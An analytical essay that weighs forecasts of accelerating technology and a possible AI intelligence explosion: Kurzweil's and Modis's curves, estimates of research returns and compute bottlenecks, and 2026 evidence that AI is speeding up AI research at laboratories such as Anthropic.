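For the first 20 years the two curves differ by 5 per cent at most, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 100 the exponential is about 150 times higher. Someone with only the first 20 years of data could not tell which curve the data followed, or how high the ceiling was. A ceiling of 1,000 would fit the same early data about as well, but the curve would bend 23 years later. Alignment Forum's *Technological forecasting* applies this warning to technology in general, and adds that all real exponential growth eventually stops.

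The same numbers show why an exponential has no "knee", the point at which Kurzweil's book says a trend turns explosive. The apparent bend depends on where the chart ends. On an ordinary chart that ends at year 50, the curve seems to take off around year 30, at 13.5 per cent of its final height. If the chart runs to year 100, the first 50 years look flat and the curve seems to take off around year 80, again at 13.5 per cent of its final height. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, the exponential is a straight line.

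Modis defines the knee in his own way, as the point where an S-curve visibly departs from the matching exponential. This happens at about 13 per cent of the ceiling, so only a sevenfold increase remains. In his historical cases, such as American oil production and world population, the remaining increase is at most 14-fold, which he considers far too little for a singularity. But a technology can start to change people's lives long before its growth slows, and assuming otherwise made Modis's own forecasts too low. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent, though he allowed for a later second wave. In 2024 the International Telecommunication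 Union estimated that 68 per cent of the whole world was online.

Kurzweil concedes that his exponential curves will eventually flatten into S-curves, but thinks this will happen only after the singularity. He relies on the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Kurzweil thinks 10⁴² is possible without producing much heat, which is still 10¹⁶ times his estimate for all human brains. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which levels off too. He may be right, but the larger curve could still level off far above human ability. Lloyd's limit is only an upper bound, and manufacturing costs, power supply or a lack of buyers could stop growth much sooner.

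Modis has also tested the idea that history itself is accelerating. His *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that an exponential trend implied new milestones of cosmic importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic trend put the next one around 2033. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a new list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. He treats the milestones as equally important, so a shorter gap before the next one means a bigger jump in complexity. The jumps fit a bell-shaped curve that is now at its peak, and he expects the next cluster, around 2050, to add less than AI.

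His evidence for a decline is weak. He fitted the curve to the first 13 milestones, and it peaks between the 13th and the 14th, so none of the fitted points lies on the falling side. The gaps between his milestones were also still shrinking. The internet came 46 years after the milestone before it, and AI came 28 years after the internet. His forecast of a slowdown is as much an extrapolation as Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity.

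### What the charts leave out

Kurzweil's most famous chart plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time to the next event, and the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, points out that such a line always leads to the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended it to his own day and found that the singularity should already be happening. The same kind of chart drawn in 1800 would have shown the singularity happening then.

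Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension invalid because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot run into the future. He meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects differ. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas the same eightfold growth from 10 million changed society. This is a good answer, but it means that the curve's shape cannot supply a date, and a forecaster must also know what level of computing is transformative. The chart may also exaggerate past acceleration, since people remember recent inventions in finer detail than ancient ones. Kurzweil combined 15 lists to avoid depending on one person's choices, but modern authors compiled all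 of them.

In *Singularity review repost*, the economist John Quiggin took only the appeal to Moore's law seriously. He thought progress outside computing had slowed greatly. A haircut took as long as it had a century earlier, and his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive by post from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. The effect of faster chips therefore depends on what computers are used for. If they go on doing mostly the same jobs, computing becomes almost free and adds less and less to economic growth. If digital methods take over one industry after another, those industries start to grow at the pace of computing, as communications did around 1990, when its rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent.

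The outcome depends on how much more computing people buy as the price falls. If a 1 per cent price cut raises the amount they buy by more than 1 per cent, computing's share of the economy grows, and if by less, it shrinks. Quiggin thought demand was only slightly above this threshold. Kurzweil replies that nanotechnology and AI will make the old limits irrelevant, for instance by assembling goods where people want them, but he is assuming success in the fields that Quiggin doubts.

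Quiggin had first posted the review as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), where a reader, Tyler Emerson, defended Kurzweil. Emerson argued that after a century of exponential growth across five technologies, the burden of proof lay on those who expected it to stop. Another reader answered that anyone who admits the trend must end some day needs a reason to expect 30 more years of it. Emerson had the stronger argument for computing, because a long record and distant physical limits are both reasons to expect the growth to continue, but neither is a reason to expect the same growth in transport or medicine.

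The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubted that technology was accelerating at all. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he compared his own lifetime with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and an 80 per cent fall in child mortality in industrial countries. He had seen mainly computers and the contraceptive pill. This is a fair challenge to sweeping claims about progress, but it does not undermine the trend in computing. As one reader replied beneath the essay, a singularity does not require past acceleration, because it could come from self-improving AI alone.

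Nordmann also accused Kurzweil's followers of applying the growth rate of Moore's law to other fields. His example was brain-machine interfaces, through which people had sent 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts extrapolated that the interfaces would reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate hard, and that a true link to the mind would require much better knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain processes. In 2023 a Stanford team reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into 62 words a minute, about 40 per cent of conversational speed. The enthusiasts were too early, but the lack of a theory of thought was less of an obstacle than Nordmann had supposed, because the team trained a neural network to recognise the signals without one.

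### The forecasts against events

Of the 108 predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil made ten years earlier, he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct. The science journalist John Rennie objects in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum) that Kurzweil reached this score by interpreting his predictions generously. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that phone users would commonly rely on translation software, and he defended this by pointing to apps that appeared at the end of 2009. He had also predicted self-driving cars on intelligent highways and sharp reductions in cancer by that year.

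Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have done fairly well. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. The price of computing fell more slowly than he hoped. His trend line for ordinary processors had $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025, and he thought specialised chips and idle computers on the internet would bring this forward to about 2020. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at $1,999. By the company's specifications, each $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ at the very low precision that some AI programs can use. He was therefore too optimistic by a factor of 6 to 190, or three to eight years at one doubling a year.

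Kurzweil was much further off about the brain. In 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of all its regions within two decades, and his book argued that working models follow closely behind the data. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that data about the brain might grow exponentially, but understanding grew only linearly. Linden has proved closer to the truth. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain, and a map of connections doesn't explain how the tissue thinks. Kurzweil also expected nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to scan the brain from inside its capillaries during the 2020s. Linden thought the spaces in the brain were too small for them, and at the end of 2026 no doctor can use such a device.

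Yet Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks far better than this record suggests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute Turing tests in which judges chatted with a person and a machine at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to adopt a human persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time. By October 2026 AI systems were producing hundreds of mathematical papers. Kurzweil's stronger claim, that a machine will do everything any human can do, has not yet come true, with three years to go.

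This progress came from neural networks that developers trained on huge amounts of text and other data. The networks are loosely inspired by biology, but nobody built them by copying scanned brain regions. Kurzweil had already written in his 2006 reply that reverse-engineering the brain was not the only source of intelligent algorithms and had not been a major one until recently. He offered reverse-engineering as something close to an existence proof that the software could be found.

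If Kurzweil's 2029 date proves right, it will support his use of falling hardware prices to predict when capable machines would arrive. Those prices were a useful guide because training neural networks takes enormous amounts of computing, even though his account of the software was wrong. A correct date would still be limited evidence of foresight, since many people have published dates and some were bound to be close. It would also lend little support to his 2045 date for the singularity, which requires another vast fall in the price of computing. He expects the singularity to merge human brains with machines, largely through nanobots, the area where his forecasts have done worst.

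## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

Past growth curves come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems take over AI research, better software will let the same computers do more research, so the next improvement will come sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one will also take more work. Most of the technical dispute about an intelligence explosion is over which effect is stronger.

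### A growth law with three outcomes

Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrates the question with a toy model. A fixed stock of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers.

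Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes 6 papers, or three months' work for two researchers, and the third takes 18 papers, or four and a half months' work for four. Progress slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The second then takes 3 papers, or a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the last. All the doublings together take eight months, by which time efficiency would be infinite. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

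The same contest can take the form of an equation. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of computers. Then

dA/dt = k·A^(1+s)

where dA/dt is the speed of improvement, k sets the starting pace, and s combines the two forces. It is positive if better AI researchers outpace the rising difficulty of ideas, and negative if they fall behind. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k·A^s. This rate climbs as software improves if s is positive, stays constant if s is zero, and falls if s is negative.

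The table starts from A = 1 and a growth rate of 1 per year, which would multiply software by 2.7 in a year if the rate stayed constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes a similar pace for recent years, with algorithms tripling in efficiency every year.

| Years | s = 0.2 | s = 0 | s = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
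| 2 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 5 | infinite | 148 | 32 |
| 10 | – | 22,026 | 243 |

When s is not zero, the solution is A = (1 − skt)^(−1/s). If s is positive, A becomes infinite at t = 1/(sk), which mathematicians call hyperbolic growth. The three columns barely differ after one year, so an observer with a year of noisy data could not tell whether the growth rate was rising or falling. Even in the column where the rate falls, software improves 243-fold in a decade, which could change the world a great deal without an intelligence explosion.

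Rather than s, researchers usually estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last but also doubles the rate at which research gets done, so growth is steady. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, s = 1 − 1/r, so s is above zero exactly when r is above 1. For example, s = 0.2 corresponds to r = 1.25, and s = −0.2 to r = 0.83. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, s moves closer to zero but keeps its sign.

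Eth and Davidson give examples that start at full automation, where the first doubling of software takes one month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the equation reaches infinity in less than three months.

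As with Solomonoff's speed explosion, no real quantity reaches infinity. A computation needs some minimum number of operations, and a fixed stock of chips performs only so many per second. As software approaches these limits, r falls below 1 and growth slows. The equation's assumptions must therefore fail before the date when it reaches infinity.

Thorstad gives the example of Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who in 1960 fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive when that day passed. The growth rate had been falling since the late 1960s, mainly because families had fewer children, so population fell behind the curve long before people ran out of room. We therefore can't infer from a positive s today how far the growth will go.

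### The case for diminishing returns

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the accelerating growth that an intelligence explosion requires. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, for example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one.

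Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, reported that research productivity behind Moore's law fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep up the pace. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

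Thorstad uses these figures against Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supported the model by supposing that computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. That would make r infinite, since capacity could keep doubling without any increase in effort. The chip data contradict Bostrom's assumption, and Thorstad is right to reject it.

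But the same data do not point to a fizzle. Over those 43 years, research productivity fell eighteen-fold, but the number of transistors rose more than a millionfold. Transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Because both grew fairly steadily, dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. If chips had been able to do chip research in proportion to their transistor count, these returns would have been more than enough for a runaway.

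On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper noted that standard models of economic growth assume strong diminishing returns. These models still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace most human work and extra output can pay for more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can overcome them in a model by assuming faster growth elsewhere. Thorstad reasonably asks for evidence that such assumptions are true, and measuring r is the most direct way to get it.

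Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponentially more computing had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind, an intelligence explosion would require computing power to grow even faster than intelligence.

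The chess figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the Elo rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one, so a linear gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. The toy model also avoids the problem, because its AI researchers never become more intelligent. Progress speeds up because the same computers can run more of them. This requires a new assumption, that enough mediocre researchers can do the work of a brilliant one.

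Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could turn runaway growth into a "growth spurt". AI might be very good at improving the parts of model training that are easy to check, such as the low-level code that runs on each chip. If that code runs at 50 per cent of the maximum efficiency, it can become at most twice as fast. Progress then depends on the parts that AI is worse at improving, such as the overall design of the network.

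One reader on the forum objected that this argument proves too much, since bottlenecks did not prevent superhuman play in chess and Go. Another pointed out that developers can often replace one input with another. If they run short of data, they can design algorithms that need less of it or use computers to generate more. These replies show that bottlenecks need not keep machines below human level. They are weaker evidence that growth would keep accelerating far above that level, which is the claim Thorstad attacks.

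His remaining evidence is mostly about hardware. Chips overheat when engineers pack in too many transistors, the smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Eth and Davidson exclude hardware from their loop, so most of these limits would not stop it directly.

Thorstad's strongest point applies to both sides' evidence. He says that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from a single moment, early in the history of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. A measurement of r has the same weakness because it describes the last few years of AI research, when humans were improving the software. After another thousandfold improvement, r could be much lower.

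### Estimates of r

If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers estimate efficiency from how much computing a program needs to reach a fixed score, and often measure effort by the number of people in the field.

Much of the data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson also cite its estimates of 1.6 for how much data game-playing programs need to learn, 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They think r is probably above 1 for AI software overall, but they give the most weight to image recognition because the other fields are less like current AI research. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found a value below 1 for chess programs.

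Later estimates extend this work to language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made estimates for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) made one for Forethought in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Tadepalli (2026) made the newest estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which also collects several of the others.

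| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Eth and Davidson | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI training | about 1 | none given |
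| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The central values tend to favour an explosion, but nearly every range includes 1. Several estimates also share data, authors or both, so the table has fewer independent estimates than rows. Ho and Whitfill stress that their measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

The choice between two published estimates of efficiency growth is enough to decide whether the equation predicts a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues get r = 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of training, which would raise r to 2.1. Another estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It is a 2.5-fold yearly improvement for the largest models, which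 would lower r to 0.83.

How suddenly a runaway would develop depends on both the value of r and the jump in pace at the start. With r = 1.07 and the starting pace used earlier, the simple equation reaches infinity in about 15 years. But Eth and Davidson expect that full automation would immediately add the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and might cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one or two. If it fell to one month, the equation would reach infinity in less than two years.

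Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how far the process would run before it reached its limits. They gave a probability of about 60 per cent that, once AI had fully automated the research, more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress would. In a comment on the article, a reader complained that half the inputs to one of their estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they are. The percentages are best read as Davidson and Houlden's considered opinions. They still suggest that an intelligence explosion in Good's sense might mean several years' progress in one, and need not produce a godlike machine overnight.

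Tadepalli's main contribution is to drop the assumption that more researchers can make up for less talent. The older models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can then become more efficient, doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform, or more capable, taking over a larger share of the tasks.

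An explosion needs fast progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, people remain a bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, a fixed workforce of AI systems has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and whether an explosion happens depends on the lower one.

The best data on efficiency measure the yearly drop in the computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli combines these data with three estimates from training and gets a growth rate of 0.92 a year. Dividing that by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, 0.86 a year, gives the 1.07 in the table.

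For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. Tadepalli also makes an assumption about how research work divides into long and short tasks, which implies that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives a value of 3.45, well above the threshold.

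Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both values exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. As Tadepalli points out, this is not a 49 per cent probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the chosen ranges and on the model being right. Efficiency had the lower value in 80 per cent of the draws, which is more informative. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The large increase in the length of tasks that AI can do is therefore weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than it appears, unless the cost of running the systems also falls fast enough.

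Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do part of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that were true, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had provided no benefit, the gain would be only 9 per cent per point.

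On these figures, published in September 2026, the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But the result is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. They also warn that a loop could accelerate only on tasks whose answers are easy to check, while AI improves much more slowly at everything else.

### Would scarce compute block the loop?

AI researchers have to test their ideas as well as think of them, and the tests use a great deal of computing. Most of these estimates leave out the testing. If millions of AI researchers share the same computers for their experiments, most of them may have to wait in a queue.

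Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce this worry to one number, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one with the other. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, they are complements, and more of one helps little without more of the other.

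If compute and labour are substitutes, the growth law above applies and r only has to exceed 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly 1, r has to exceed a higher threshold, which is 2 when compute carries half the weight in research, for example. If compute and labour are complements, fixed compute caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

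To estimate the elasticity, they assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the amount of research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They then analysed the data in two ways:

- **Raw compute.** Research depends on labour and the total amount of compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, a laboratory would use about 380 times as much compute per employee.
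- **Frontier experiments.** Research depends on labour and the number of experiments that a laboratory can run at close to the size of its latest model. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two analyses disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the leading models. Over the period, laboratories spent a growing share of their research spending on compute and a shrinking share on wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Buyers who spend a larger share of their money on something that has become cheaper are using it to replace other things, so by this measure compute is a substitute for labour. But the leading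 models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Buyers who spend a larger share on something that has become more expensive find it hard to do without, so by this measure experiments are a complement to labour.

Neither analysis is clearly right. If raw compute were the correct measure, adding the size of the latest training runs should not have changed the elasticity, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The frontier version also has a data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, when the analysis depends on measuring that number. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that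 experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent.

Eth and Davidson think that better algorithms could ease the shortage of computing power by reducing how much experiments and training runs need. That works if researchers keep testing models of the same capability, but if they use each gain to train a more capable model on all their computers, a full-scale test will still take all of them. Learning more from small tests is more promising. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many experiments. AI systems doing the research would ease the shortage if they became better than people at such predictions, but the data from before 2025 can't show whether they will.

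Fixed compute might also limit what better algorithms can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that past improvements in algorithms had helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until developers had enough compute to exploit them, and a software-only loop would stall. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods to suit it. If the supply stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that work well with a fixed amount.

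A compute bottleneck would weaken forecasts of an explosion within months more than forecasts of one this century. Whitfill and Wu hold hardware fixed because they are studying the short run. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If compute and labour are complements, progress would continue, but only about as fast as people and machines could build and power more computers.

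The laboratories could narrow the disagreement without waiting for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a laboratory gives its research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compares their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

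## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

By late 2026, AI systems were doing part of AI research. METR had examined one laboratory's internal records to see how much faster its models were improving. How much AI can help with research depends on what it does well, and its abilities are very uneven.

### Where machines are already superhuman

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions the announcement of a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of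 that space into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, and proof checkers accepted a formal version.

A third result concerns matrix multiplication, the basic operation of neural networks. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. The method taught in schools takes about n³, and decades of human work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. This need not make AI cheaper to train, because earlier record-setting methods save time only on matrices too large for any real computer. The proof also establishes that no method can have a lower exponent, which puts a hard limit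 on one way of improving AI.

The best specialists had failed to solve these problems for decades, so AI can now do some mathematical research that no person had managed. But mathematics suits current AI unusually well, because a system can make a huge number of attempts and use a proof checker to find one that is correct.

Epoch AI tested work that has no such checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

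*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary benchmarks make AI look more capable than Epoch AI's tasks do. Designers often set the difficulty relative to older models rather than people, the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Epoch AI's tasks instead require a model to gather context and use tools, as the organisation's staff do. The 11 tasks in the October round included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

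In the October round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent each. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65. Because scores can rise this quickly, a failure on every task in November is poor evidence that models will still fail in a year or two. It does show that the existence claim was not yet true in 2026, since these are ordinary tasks for skilled staff, well short of the most demanding intellectual work.

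One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reaches a similar conclusion through less formal tests. Working from single prompts, Fable 5.2 wrote six games for a tiny keyboard that had no public instructions, and used agendas from 201 local governments to plan a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming public projects. The post calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence because it still falls well behind people on parts of many tasks.

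### A faster index

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges such varied results into a single number, so two models with similar scores can differ considerably in particular skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The software score probably matters more for AI research.

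Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. This is weak evidence of acceleration, because a single release can beat a trend by luck or timing, and published scores can change, as GPT-6 Astra's did when it rose from 166 to 169 during the autumn.

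Public scores also omit the models that laboratories have not released, which are most likely to be helping with research. These internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise continued at the same rate, though thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue this.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

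METR gained access to those internal scores between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

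The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. The 1.4 estimate matters because, as METR acknowledges, Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the apparent acceleration is one company catching up with its rivals. METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, such as signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

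METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute, but most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data. Their judgement therefore carries more weight than it would if they had predicted the acceleration.

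Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

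Some evidence suggests that Anthropic was not exaggerating. Its public risk report in August had put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. That version called a higher figure plausible, though Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research.

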